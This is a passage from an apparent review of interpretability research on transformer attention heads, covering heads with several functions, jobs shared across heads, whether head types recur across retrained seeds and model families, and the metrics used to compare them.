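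The most consistent division was by depth. In both models, most heads in the last two or three layers separated from the rest, whichever images the researchers used. Finer divisions depended on the images. When the researchers split the base model's heads into three clusters, the third contained heads from the final three layers on CIFAR-100, but heads scattered across the network on ImageNet. But even the change with depth looks gradual. On a two-dimensional map of the small model's heads, each layer's average position generally lay between those of the layers on either side, although the map captured only 19% of the variation.

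This signature measures how sharply a head focuses but not where. Two heads that always focus equally sharply on different parts of the image would have the same signature, so clusters based on location could exist and the signature would not reveal them.

A low average silhouette can also hide a small, distinct group of heads. Książek and colleagues drew a map for each head that gives similar colours to patches with strong attention between them. In 6 heads of the small model and 9 of the base model, all in layers 1 to 4, the maps consisted of horizontal or vertical stripes. Even within this group, some heads had striped maps on every image, while one had them on only 56%.

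### Heads with several jobs

L1H4, a head in a four-layer model with no feed-forward blocks, is an early example of a head with several behaviours. On ordinary web text and code, it most often reads from the last few tokens. It also acts as an induction head, and at the start of an indented line of code it often reads from an earlier line with deeper indentation. All three behaviours matter to the model's predictions. Researchers wrote prompts that called for each behaviour and, at the key position, forced the head to read only from the start of the text. The share of correct predictions fell from 93% to 25% on the induction prompts, from 100% to 4% on the indentation prompts, and from 100% to 80% on the recent-token prompts.

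In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) checked every head in GPT-2 small for multiple functions. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long list. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "the next token is 'board', because 'board' followed this token earlier".

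Kissane and colleagues trained an autoencoder on each layer's head outputs, joined end to end before the matrix $W_O$. Each feature direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ therefore consists of 12 slices, one per head, and the length of a slice indicates how much that head contributes to the feature. Head $k$'s share of feature $i$ is

$$h_{i,k}=\frac{\|\mathbf{d}_{i,k}\|}{\sum_j\|\mathbf{d}_{i,j}\|}$$

In a layer with three heads and slices of length 6, 3 and 1, the shares would be 60%, 30% and 10%.

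One study examined the ten features in which each head's share was largest. All ten were closely related in only 14 of the 144 heads, so the study estimates that about 90% of heads do at least two different tasks. This figure depends on how strictly one defines a task. In another 8 heads, only one or two features didn't fit. All ten features of L5H10 track the context of the text, but some of the contexts are unrelated, so one could say that the head has one general job or several narrow ones. The method could also make some heads look more mixed than they are, because every head has a top ten, even if other heads contribute more to those features.

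Kissane and colleagues confirmed one case without using the autoencoder. L10H2 appeared to copy digits (as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8") and to complete web addresses. They ablated each head in layer 10 on prompts for both tasks, and removing L10H2 hurt performance the most on both.

They also found that two induction heads in layer 5 respond to different amounts of repetition. L5H5 has an induction score of about 0.7 with only one matching token. L5H1 scores below 0.3 with one matching token but above 0.7 when at least two in a row match. When the researchers replaced a token in longer matches in real text, leaving only one matching token, L5H1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5 still scored 0.43. The standard test would give both heads the same label because it uses a random sequence shown twice, where almost every token in the second copy has a long match before it.

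### Four case studies from HeadVis

Luger and colleagues built HeadVis to study how heads behave on a broad range of text, which can differ from how they behave on the task where researchers first noticed them. The tool shows a head's attention on many texts and can split an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the position attended to. Luger and colleagues used it to examine several heads in Claude Haiku 3.5.

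One was an early-layer head that Anthropic researchers had previously studied for its role in helping the model track the width of a line of text. It reads from one line break to an earlier one. On ordinary text, it also links the pieces of years and long words that the model splits into several tokens. It reads from "776" back to "1" in 1776, and from "ability" back to "interpret" in "interpretability".

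Different tokens can produce similar activations, so the three behaviours could still have been a single operation within the head. To check, Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs with the largest outputs. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data varies most. All three sets of activations separated into clusters that matched the three behaviours. Few examples fell outside these behaviours, so the researchers are fairly confident that the head does several unrelated jobs. A stronger test, which they haven't done, would be to build three heads that each do one job and check whether together they reproduce the original.

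Even in this unusually clean case, the labels do not fully describe the head's behaviour. The researchers expected the head to respond to all years from 1000 to 1999, because the model splits them all in the same way. When they tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986.

An attention head can write along many directions, so it can do several jobs while keeping their outputs distinct for later layers. For example, it can use different directions for years, words and line breaks. A single neuron in a feed-forward block always writes along the same direction, so later layers need input from other neurons to distinguish its different meanings.

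Another head turned out to be general, although it had looked specialised. Anthropic researchers had earlier found that it selects the answer to multiple-choice questions. In HeadVis, none of the texts that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. It also helps the model classify the sentiment of a text and identify the speaker in a dialogue. In each case, it seems to copy content that earlier layers have marked as relevant. Its activations formed one continuous cloud instead of separate clusters.

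The features that drive this head differ from task to task, so it could still be doing many separate jobs. Luger and colleagues therefore took the "correct answer" feature and looked for others that the head's key weights map close to it. They found other features that mark relevant content, even though these features are nearly perpendicular to one another in the residual stream. Their best guess is that the head has one general job, but they can't describe that job precisely enough to test the description on new text.

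A third head, in the middle of the model, attends to the item in a list that doesn't belong. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and state that all five are in a given country, though one isn't. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Random attention would favour the foreign city 20% of the time.

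The head does this through its query and key weights, which reverse the similarity between a country and its own cities. After Luger and colleagues subtracted the averages, a country's query vector had a cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and about 0 with the keys of other cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities are slightly similar (0.17).

This rule covers only part of what the head does on ordinary text. In one example, "Ivory" (from "Ivory Coast") attended strongly to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia from another word to the position of "a". Replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia reduced attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries tested, the median was 0.27. The head was still responding to a country that didn't fit,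 but the attention pattern alone would not have shown this. Other examples had no odd one out, or no places at all.

Luger and colleagues' work on induction heads provides more evidence of a continuum. Besides the head that matches "gleam" with "dream" by sound, which the standard induction score misses, they found heads that match words with their translations or opposites, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first item of one list with the first item of another. These heads copy as other induction heads do but attend according to different criteria, so whether they belong to the same type as exact matchers depends on the definition.

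### Jobs spread over several heads

Labelling each head separately won't describe a job well if several heads share it. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested this in *Progress on Attention*, a preliminary 2025 update from Anthropic, by training a network to imitate an attention layer in an 18-layer model. The network learned 100,000 features, each of which could move information using its own mixture of the heads' attention patterns. A second version, in which each feature could use only one head, needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

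Jermyn and colleagues took this as moderate evidence that models spread jobs over several heads. The comparison is somewhat biased toward that conclusion, because a network that can mix patterns is more flexible, so it should do at least as well in any model. They also trained sparse autoencoders on value vectors from two layers, separately and together. The joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features for the same accuracy, which suggests that some jobs extend across layers too.

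They then used k-means to cluster the features by which heads they relied on. Some clusters had a clear meaning, such as induction in general, induction in code, or predicting punctuation that separates items. They had expected a few large clusters for broad behaviours like copying and many small ones for narrow behaviours. Instead, cluster sizes followed a smooth curve with no sign of two populations, however many clusters they used. They concluded that these features probably don't form discrete families according to how much information they move.

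Bushnaq and colleagues find that L1H1 in their four-layer model attends to the previous token and also helps to find syntax boundaries such as commas, brackets and line breaks. The two jobs use the same query piece but different key pieces. Most heads in the layer also attend to syntax boundaries, but at different distances. L1H0 and L1H5 read from boundaries a few tokens back, while L1H4 can read from much earlier ones. Fewer heads share the job of linking "is" to an earlier "it" or "there". The pieces for that job act mainly in L1H3, with a smaller contribution from L1H5.

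Luger and colleagues nevertheless wrote in 2026 that they had no confirmed example in a real language model of "attention superposition", a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. The previous-token behaviour that Bushnaq and colleagues describe wouldn't qualify, because it is already visible in individual heads. They also distinguish between spreading a job over several heads and superposition, which they define as fitting more jobs into a set of heads than there are heads. Their results show a job spread over several heads, but not necessarily superposition.

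### Alternatives to one label per head

One alternative is soft membership, which gives each head a degree of membership in every cluster. In a common version, the degrees add up to 1 and are proportional to $1/d^2$, where $d$ is the head's distance from the cluster's centre. With two clusters, a head at distances 1 and 2 from the centres gets memberships of 0.8 and 0.2. A head at distances 10 and 20 gets the same memberships, although it is far from both clusters.

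Soft membership suits heads that vary continuously, but it describes heads with several jobs poorly. A membership of 0.5 in each of two clusters could mean that a head is halfway between two behaviours, or that it does both completely. Adding a third job would lower the first two memberships, even if the head still did those jobs as well as before.

Scoring each head separately for each job avoids this problem and lets a head have several labels or none. *Cognitive Mirrors* scores heads for eight reasoning functions. MAPS computes its scores from the weights and often finds several relations in one head. However, each label still needs a threshold if its scores vary continuously, and the list of jobs includes only those that researchers have thought of.

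Researchers can also classify parts of heads. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits a head's weights into perpendicular directions and finds that even Name Movers contain several overlapping functions. Sparse autoencoders and the method of Bushnaq and colleagues provide other kinds of parts, which can span several heads. Ideally, the line-width head's three jobs would become three separate parts.

This approach greatly increases the number of things to classify. Jermyn and colleagues used 100,000 features for one layer, whereas GPT-2 small has 144 heads in total. It can also split up jobs that belong together. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of induction features, each for a different next token, although one general copying rule might describe them better. Researchers then have to group the features, and Jermyn and colleagues found a smooth distribution of cluster sizes, which suggests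 that features don't fall into neat groups either.

### Hard labels as a way to choose heads

Assigning each head to a single type can still help researchers decide which heads to study. Luger and colleagues begin by plotting all of a model's heads by scores such as the induction score, because heads with extreme scores often do something interpretable. This approach works even if there is no gap between high and low scores and a head has more than one job. A researcher who wants to study induction can start with the 20 highest-scoring heads even if the twenty-first scores almost as high.

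Luger and colleagues chose the line-width head because its behaviours separated cleanly, and they describe it as about as clean an example as they had found. A catalogue of heads chosen this way would make heads in general look more distinct than they are.

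## Do the same groups form when a model is retrained from another seed?

Suppose a model has two previous-token heads in layer 3, and the same model retrained from another seed has only one, in layer 4. The type has recurred, but the layer hasn't, and the two original heads can't each have their own counterpart. A researcher needs only the type to recur to claim that models of this design learn to track the previous token. To know where to look for such heads in a new model, the researcher also needs the layer to recur. To reuse a head-by-head explanation of one model for another, the researcher needs a counterpart for every head in the explanation.

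### Previous-token heads in the Pythia seeds

Several of the studies below use the *PolyPythias* set of retrained models. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine new versions of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and released 154 checkpoints (copies saved during training) for each version. A new seed changes the starting weights. It also changes the training sequences, because the training code shuffles the documents before joining them. Differences between the retrained models can therefore come from either source.

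The retrained models reach similar accuracy but often give different answers. On two multiple-choice tests, pairs of them scored about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their heads therefore probably don't correspond perfectly. Two of the 410-million-parameter runs, seeds 3 and 4, had spikes in training loss and ended with unusually low accuracy, so studies that include them may find more variation than normal training produces.

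Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, used ten English stories to compute the previous-token score of every head in the nine seeds at four of these sizes. Trott recorded the highest score in each model at each of 16 checkpoints. This score rose sharply at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. The curves for two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99. Any two curves that rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly, so this correlation is mostly evidence that the timing recurs.

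The layer where previous-token heads formed was less consistent. In the smallest model, which has 24 heads in six layers, the strongest ones formed in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed. Trott repeated the analysis with a different score, the ratio of a head's previous-token attention to its current-token attention. The timing results still held, but the position results changed. Trott measured only attention, so the study doesn't show whether the heads made the same use of the tokens they attended to.

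Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that help settle the meaning of an ambiguous word. In "She liked the marinated lamb", such a head should attend to "marinated" when it processes "lamb". They tested all nine seeds of the 14-million-parameter model. In each seed, attention to the clarifying word changed most between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to that word was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the others.

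This may be the same result as Trott's. The clarifying word always came just before the ambiguous one in these sentences, so any previous-token head would have scored highly. Rivière and Trott found one such head in the original Pythia model. Head 2 in layer 3 gave "marinated" and similar words 76% of its attention, but in phrases like "friendly sort of lamb" it attended mainly to "of". Head 1 in the same layer still attended to "friendly". Rivière and Trott did not run this control on the nine seeds, so some of the heads they found there are probably previous-token heads. They also write that all the seeds saw the same data in the same order, which conflicts with van der Wal and colleagues' description.

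### Refits that start from the same weights

Head numbers are arbitrary when two models start from different random weights. If the models start from the same weights, head 5 in one is initially identical to head 5 in the other, and the two could learn the same behaviour. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Survives the Reset*, using a model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer. They started three runs with the same random weights in every layer and varied only the token embeddings, the order of the data and the tokenizer. They repeated this with layers already trained on English. After training, they scored all 144 heads on repeated random tokens, with thresholds of 0.5 for previous-token heads and 0.3 for induction heads.

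| Starting weights | Type | Heads above the threshold in at least one run | Heads above it in all three runs | Correlation of scores between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Previous-token | 10 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Random | Induction | 12 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Trained on English | Previous-token | 6 | 2 | 0.92 |
| Trained on English | Induction | 4 | 3 | 0.97 |

With random starting weights, both types recurred, but in different heads. No two runs shared an induction head, so each run had four on average. If induction heads always formed in the same layer, two runs with four each would share 1.3 on average. The lack of overlap suggests they formed in different layers.

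When layers were trained on English, the heads that recurred in every run were those that already did the job at the start of training. Matching head numbers are therefore a sign that one model's heads came from the other, or that both models' heads came from the same earlier model.

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) trains much smaller transformers, with three layers and one head per layer. An induction circuit needs two heads in different layers, so there are three possible circuits. Which one forms depends on the starting weights, but not simply on which circuit starts with the largest ones, because two of the circuits share a component and strengthening one also helps the other.

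Some heads do favour a particular layer. *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (2026) compares the heads it selects as specialised across separate training runs of video-generation models. Two runs of a 760-million-parameter model had five selected head positions in common, compared with 0.82 expected by chance. All five were in the first block, but within that block the two runs agreed on individual heads no more often than chance would predict. The overlap arose because the selected heads were concentrated in the first block in both runs.

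### Matching every head

The studies above start from a known type of head. Bali and colleagues instead looked for a counterpart for every head, labelled or not. They trained 1,210 models across 26 designs. The 24 smaller designs covered every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, and two training algorithms, with and without feed-forward blocks. They trained each of these 50 times on 2 billion tokens. The other two designs were the size of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers, and they trained each five times on 9 billion tokens.

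For each design, they chose one refit $m$ as an anchor and compared its attention patterns with those of the other refits on 100 short prompts. The stability of head $h$ is

$$S(h)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\ \max_{h'}\ \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\!\big(A^{m}_{h}(p),\,A^{n}_{h'}(p)\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of refits, $P$ is the set of prompts, and $h'$ runs over the heads in the same layer of refit $n$. Suppose that there are two other refits with two candidates each. If the average similarities are 0.9 and 0.4 in one refit, and 0.3 and 0.7 in the other, the head's stability is the average of 0.9 and 0.7, or 0.8.

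In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability was about 1.0 in layer 1 and fell to about 0.70 in layer 5 before rising again. Other designs showed a similar pattern. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models, and in the 8- and 12-layer models the least stable layer was 40% to 80% of the way through. When Bali and colleagues let heads match any layer, the best matches for middle-layer heads were also more spread out over neighbouring layers.

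### What would an unrelated head score?

Unrelated heads could also reach a stability of 0.70, because the measure includes attention to the first token. By Papamichalis and Ruane's formula, two heads that each put 60% of their attention on that token at every position have a cosine similarity of at least 0.69, wherever the rest of their attention goes.

Taking the best match raises the score further. Suppose the similarities between unrelated heads follow a normal distribution with an average of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The best of 8 candidates would score about 0.71 on average, the best of 16 about 0.76, and the best of all 64 heads in an 8-layer model about 0.85. Averaging over 49 other refits makes these figures more precise but doesn't lower them. Bali and colleagues acknowledge that stability was slightly higher when heads could match any layer because there were more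 candidates. The same effect may partly explain why the gap between layers was a little smaller in models with 16 heads per layer than in models with 8.

Several heads can also share one match. If the anchor has five first-token heads and a refit has only one, all five can have near-perfect stability, whereas a one-to-one matching would leave four of them without a good match. Stability therefore measures whether the refit contains a similar head, which is closer to whether the type recurs than to whether each head has its own counterpart.

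Bali and colleagues report no score for unrelated heads, but they compared each head with the others in its own layer of the same model. These similarities were also high in early and late layers and lowest in the middle. In the early and late layers, a head could therefore score high against almost any candidate. Scores in the middle could be lower because heads there are more distinct from one another, even if training reproduces them just as reliably. A fairer test would compare a head's best match in the retrained model with its best match among the other heads in its own layer. If the match in the retrained model is no closer, there is little evidence that the head has an individual counterpart there.

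Stability also does not account for the OV circuit, so a Name Mover could match a Negative Name Mover. Ruling this out would require comparing the matched heads' outputs, or patching the heads and checking whether they change the answer in the same way.

### Prompt length, optimisers and the residual stream

Stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 words. Bali and colleagues suggest that longer texts give heads more ways to differ. But short prompts also inflate the score, because the first few tokens have few earlier tokens to read from. The cosine similarity between the ideal previous-token and first-token heads, which was 0.5 on four tokens, is $2/N$ on $N$ tokens, or 0.40 for 5 tokens and 0.04 for 50. Some of the decline would therefore occur even if the heads in the refits were equally similar at every length.

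The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights during training, also made a difference. Most of the comparisons above used Adam. Switching to AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models without feed-forward blocks. Perplexity barely changed. Layers with larger query weights also tended to be less stable. The correlation was negative in all 18 designs with at least four layers, ranging from −0.03 to −0.96. (In the two-layer designs it was always exactly 1 or −1, as it must be with two points.)

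Bali and colleagues conclude that controlling the growth of weights makes heads more reproducible. Smaller weights could also raise the similarity score by flattening the attention patterns. For example, suppose two heads each give a different one of four tokens a score of 5 and the others 0. The softmax then produces sharp patterns with a cosine similarity of 0.01. If the highest score is only 1, the patterns are much flatter and their similarity is 0.72, although the two heads still give different tokens the highest score. Checking whether AdamW also makes heads within one model more alike would help to separate these explanations.

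The residual stream was more stable than the heads in every comparison. This is plausible because a layer sums its heads' outputs, and different sets of heads can produce the same sum. But Bali and colleagues measured the residual stream with CKA and the heads with best-match cosine similarity. The two scales aren't comparable, so it is hard to say how much more stable the residual stream is.

They also tested whether unstable heads matter less. For each layer of the anchor, they correlated the heads' stability with the rise in perplexity after zero ablation. The correlations were small and noisy but tended to become negative in later layers, where less stable heads were somewhat more important than their neighbours. This is weak evidence, because with eight heads in a layer a correlation must be stronger than about ±0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, but it gives some reason not to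 dismiss heads without a good match as noise.

### One task, different numbers of heads

Patching tests more directly whether heads in different training runs have the same causal role. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, used ten training runs of Pythia-160M, the original and the nine new seeds. Their main task was Wang and colleagues' "Mary and John" problem. They took two prompts with different answers, copied the outputs of a few heads at the last token from one prompt's forward pass into the other's, and checked whether the model switched to the first prompt's answer. They then searched for the smallest set of heads that switched the answer in more than 90% of 1,000 prompt pairs.

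All ten models solved the task with an accuracy of 91% to 99%, but the size of the smallest set varied:

| Heads needed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

(The set of five is the smallest that a search found. An exhaustive test showed that no pair was enough in that run, but a set of three or four might be.)

Some of this variation comes from the threshold, because a head that switches the answer 89% of the time doesn't count as sufficient. But the best single head switched the answer for 99.4% of pairs in one run and only 23.6% in another, a difference that doesn't depend on the threshold. A head that performs a task alone has no exact counterpart in a model that divides the task among three heads. The number of sufficient heads can also change within one training run while accuracy stays high.

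The number of heads doesn't always vary, though. He and colleagues ran the same test on five models that share GPT-2 small's design and differ only in their seed. Each model needed two heads, and in each only one of the 10,296 possible pairs was sufficient. Whether a task divides among heads in the same way across seeds may therefore depend on the design or the training method. For induction, the search in the Pythia models found no sufficient set with fewer than 12 heads, so even a familiar type of head may work as part of a large group.

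### A signature from perturbing the weights

Attention patterns record what a head does at one moment. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, based a signature on how a head's weights develop over training. At each checkpoint, they perturb one head's weights while leaving the rest of the model alone, and measure how much the loss (the model's prediction error) rises. If $n$ is the number of training samples and $\beta$ sets how strongly the perturbations favour weights with low loss, the estimate is

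$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\text{average loss after perturbation}-\text{original loss}\big)$$

The perturbations are small random steps, combined with a pull towards lower loss and a pull back to the original weights. In the study, $n\beta$ is 30. If the loss rises from 3.0 to an average of 3.2, the estimate is $30 \times 0.2 = 6$.

The refined local learning coefficient, the quantity behind this estimate, measures how precisely training has to set the head's weights. It depends on the volume of the region around the trained weights where the loss rises by less than some tolerance. For very small tolerances, the coefficient is the number of times this volume halves when the tolerance halves. If the loss rises as $x^2$ along a single weight $x$, halving the tolerance divides the region's width by $\sqrt2$, so the coefficient is 1/2. If it rises as $x^4$, the loss is flatter near the minimum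 and the coefficient is 1/4. A high coefficient means the head holds a lot of information that the model's predictions depend on.

The theory assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues don't guarantee the absolute values, but they expect the estimates to rank heads correctly.

They applied the method to a model with two layers of eight heads and no feed-forward blocks. Each head's signature was its curve of estimates over training. They also labelled the heads by their behaviour, independently of these signatures. Layer 0 had two previous-token heads and one current-token head, which reads from its own position. Layer 1 had two induction heads. They called the other 11 "multigram heads", because removing them mostly harmed the model's prediction of common token sequences, including sequences with gaps.

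When they clustered the curves with k-means, one layer at a time, the clusters matched these types. Heads of the same type had curves of similar height and shape, with turning points at similar times. In layer 1, all four algorithms they tried separated the induction heads from the rest. In layer 0, the result depended more on the algorithm. With three clusters, some algorithms isolated the current-token head and others isolated a multigram head, L0H0. They chose the number of clusters by eye, and standard checks such as the silhouette score were little help with only eight heads per layer.

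The coefficient measures complexity, so heads with different functions could have similar curves. It can also differ between heads of the same type. At the end of training, the two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on general text, but L1H6 had a higher one on computer code. Consistent with this, ablating L1H6 did the most damage on repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters.

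### Applying the clusters to new seeds

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues then trained three more models from different seeds. The same types appeared in all of them, in varying numbers and positions:

| Seed | Current-token head | Previous-token heads | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | L0H5 | L0H1, L0H4 | L1H6, L1H7 |
| 2 | L0H6 | L0H1 | L1H0 |
| 3 | L0H2 | L0H4 | L1H6 |
| 4 | L0H6 | L0H0, L0H3 | L1H1, L1H3 |

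Two of the four models have half as many previous-token and induction heads as the other two, so these heads can't be matched one-to-one across all four. Each type appears in the same layer in every model, but a two-layer model permits no other arrangement. An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so the previous-token heads must be in the first layer and the induction heads in the second.

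The clusters fitted to seed 1 were kept, and each head in the new models was assigned to the cluster with the most similar curve. This is a stricter test than clustering each model afresh, because the new models had no influence on the clusters. Most heads ended up with others of their type. The two reported exceptions were both in layer 0. In seed 2, a previous-token head joined the current-token cluster, and in seed 3 the current-token head didn't stand out from the rest.

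These exceptions are few, but they matter because 37 of the 48 heads in the three new models are multigram heads, so labelling every head "multigram" would be right 77% of the time. Only 11 heads belong to the other types, and the exceptions involve two of them. The clusters for induction heads carried over well, but the evidence for the finer distinctions in layer 0 comes from very few heads.

In follow-up work, *Structural Inference* (2025) extends the perturbation method to measure each head's susceptibility, which describes how the head responds to particular patterns in the data. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) applies this to the same two-layer model and three others trained from different seeds. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) gives each of 780,000 tokens in context a vector with one susceptibility per head and then clusters the tokens, so its clusters describe patterns in text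 rather than groups of heads. This line of work has not tested whether the refined local learning coefficient would give clusters of heads that carry over between seeds in a model with dozens of layers.

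## Do the same groups appear in larger models and other families?

Refits of one model have the same number of layers and heads and split text into the same tokens. Models of different sizes or from different developers may share none of these, so researchers need other grounds for saying that heads in two such models correspond. Trott lists five: the heads can do the same job, form at the same point in training, sit at similar depths, connect to the same kinds of heads, or occupy the same region of weight space. Trott treats the first as the minimum and the other four as extra evidence.

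### Depth, shares and inputs

To compare positions, researchers usually divide the layer number by the number of layers. Layer $\ell$ of a model with $L$ layers then corresponds, in a model with $L'$ layers, to layer

$$\ell'=\ell\cdot\frac{L'}{L}$$

Layer 6 of 12 in GPT-2 small corresponds by relative depth to layer 40 of 80 in Llama-3.1 70B. The match is coarse because one layer of GPT-2 small covers the same fraction of the model's depth as nearly seven layers of Llama. GPT-2 small's sixth layer runs from 5/12 to 6/12 of its depth, which overlaps layers 34 to 40 in Llama. The 12 heads in that layer therefore correspond to 448 heads across those seven Llama layers.

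The conversion assumes that each stage of processing takes up the same fraction of every model. A larger model might instead do simple jobs in the same few layers as a small one and use the extra layers for something else. An induction circuit, for example, needs only two layers, however deep the model is.

Published head positions give a rough test of whether the same groups appear in larger models and other families. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* gives induction scores for BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, and Qwen2-0.5B. Gould and colleagues identify the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B, and *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) identifies one in Llama-2-7B. In GPT-2 small, three of the four induction heads in the "Mary and John" circuit are in layer 5, and the best-known successor head is in layer 9 (counting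 from 0).

| Type | Other model | Layers predicted from GPT-2 small | Layer of the head found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Qwen2-0.5B (24 layers) | L10–L11 | L11 |
| Induction | BLOOM-560M (24 layers) | L10–L11 | L10 |
| Successor | Pythia-1.4B (24 layers) | L18–L19 | L12 |
| Successor | Llama-2-7B (32 layers) | L24–L26 | L20 |

The conversion works for the strongest induction heads, although the ten strongest in BLOOM range from L7 to L18. It is far less accurate for successor heads. Trott also found that previous-token heads in four sizes of Pythia didn't match well by relative depth, though they tended to be strongest in the middle layers. Broad trends may hold across models better than the positions of single types do. Elhelo and Geva found that GPT-4o could describe a pattern for 60% to 96% of heads in the middle and upper layers of both GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, but for only 20%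 to 60% of heads in the early and last layers.

Using the share of heads in a type, instead of the number, adjusts for larger models having more heads, but the share also depends on how wide the heads are. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) compares models that differ only in how they divide the same total width into heads. Models with fewer, wider heads had about as many retrieval heads as the others. If a model with 1,000 heads and a model with 500 wider heads each have 40 retrieval heads, the share is 4% in the first and 8% in the second.

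Shared inputs are harder to arrange when the tokenisers differ, because the same sentence can produce attention patterns of different sizes, which researchers can't compare entry by entry. They can convert both patterns to whole words by adding up the attention to each word's tokens and averaging over the tokens that attend to them. But this changes some scores. For example, a previous-token head that attends from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability" looks, after the conversion, like a head that attends to its own word. Repeated random tokens avoid the problem because each model can have its own random sequence, and researchers still know which positions a given type of head should attend to.

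### Induction, successor and retrieval heads

Induction heads are the group found most consistently across models. Olsson and colleagues reported them in 2022 in models of many sizes, and researchers have since found them in every language model family mentioned so far that has been tested for them. The highest induction scores are 0.97 in BLOOM-560M and 0.99 in Qwen2-0.5B, close to the 0.98 reported for Llama-3-8B. The number of strong induction heads varies more, with at least ten of BLOOM's 384 heads scoring above 0.85, compared with five of Qwen's 336.

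Duplicate-token heads vary much more. The strongest scores 0.89 in Qwen but only 0.32 in BLOOM.

Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, which they called evidence for a "weak form of universality". They also studied the input to these heads. In Pythia-1.4B, they used a sparse autoencoder to find features for a number's last digit. The feature for 2 is active on "2", "32", "February" and "twelve". A simple classifier trained to identify the last digit of numerals was also right for 94 of 102 other tokens, such as months and letters. Gould and colleagues report similar representations in other models. The definition of a successor head doesn't require these features, so finding them in several models is a separate similarity and makes the evidence stronger than high scores alone would.

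The evidence for a successor head in Llama-2-7B is weaker. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* removed heads to find those that matter for continuing sequences, and labelled L20H17 a successor head because it resembled L9H1 in GPT-2 small. Its successor score was 33.3%, far above the average of 0.46%, and only 12 of the model's 1,024 heads picked out the next item at all. But Gould and colleagues require a score above 50%, so L20H17 would not qualify unless the two papers compute the score differently.

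Wu and colleagues reported in 2024 that about 5% of heads passed their threshold for retrieval heads in every model they tested, while 45% to 73% scored exactly zero. These models all have heads of the same width, so the results can't distinguish a constant share of heads from the constant number found in 2026. Wu and colleagues also found nearly the same retrieval heads in base models and models derived from them, such as Qwen 1.5 14B before and after chat training. This shows that further training preserves the heads. Because the derived models inherited their weights, it isn't evidence that the heads form independently.

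Tests on newer models show that the label also depends on the language of the test. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) looked for retrieval heads in English, Chinese, German, Swahili and Afrikaans:

| Model | Retrieval heads shared by all five languages |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.9% |
| Phi-3.5 | 41.5% |

In Phi-3.5, 20.3% of the retrieval heads passed only in English. Some of this may reflect how well the model knows each language. Under Wu and colleagues' definition, a head scores only when the model produces the right token, so a model that fails a test in Swahili will seem to have fewer retrieval heads in that language. The choice of test also affects which heads are identified. *DySCO* (2026), a method for improving answers about long texts, picks heads by how much attention they give to relevant passages, because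 heads chosen this way work well across more tasks than heads chosen for copying.

The same type of head can also appear in different models but be more important in some than in others. Larger models seem to rely more on function-vector heads and less on induction heads to learn from examples.

### Circuits across training and scale

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied whole circuits instead of single types of head in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and followed each over 300 billion training tokens. At each checkpoint, they estimated how much each connection between components mattered for a task, then searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. The four tasks included Wang and colleagues' "Mary and John" problem and completing "The war lasted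 from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

Each type of head appeared at a similar time in models of different sizes. Induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, and Name Movers formed between 2 and 8 billion. Trott later found a similar pattern for previous-token heads, whose training curves had an average correlation of 0.95 between models of different sizes. Trott also found that the strongest previous-token head was stronger in larger models. This may be partly because the strongest is picked from 384 heads in the largest model and only 24 in the smallest.

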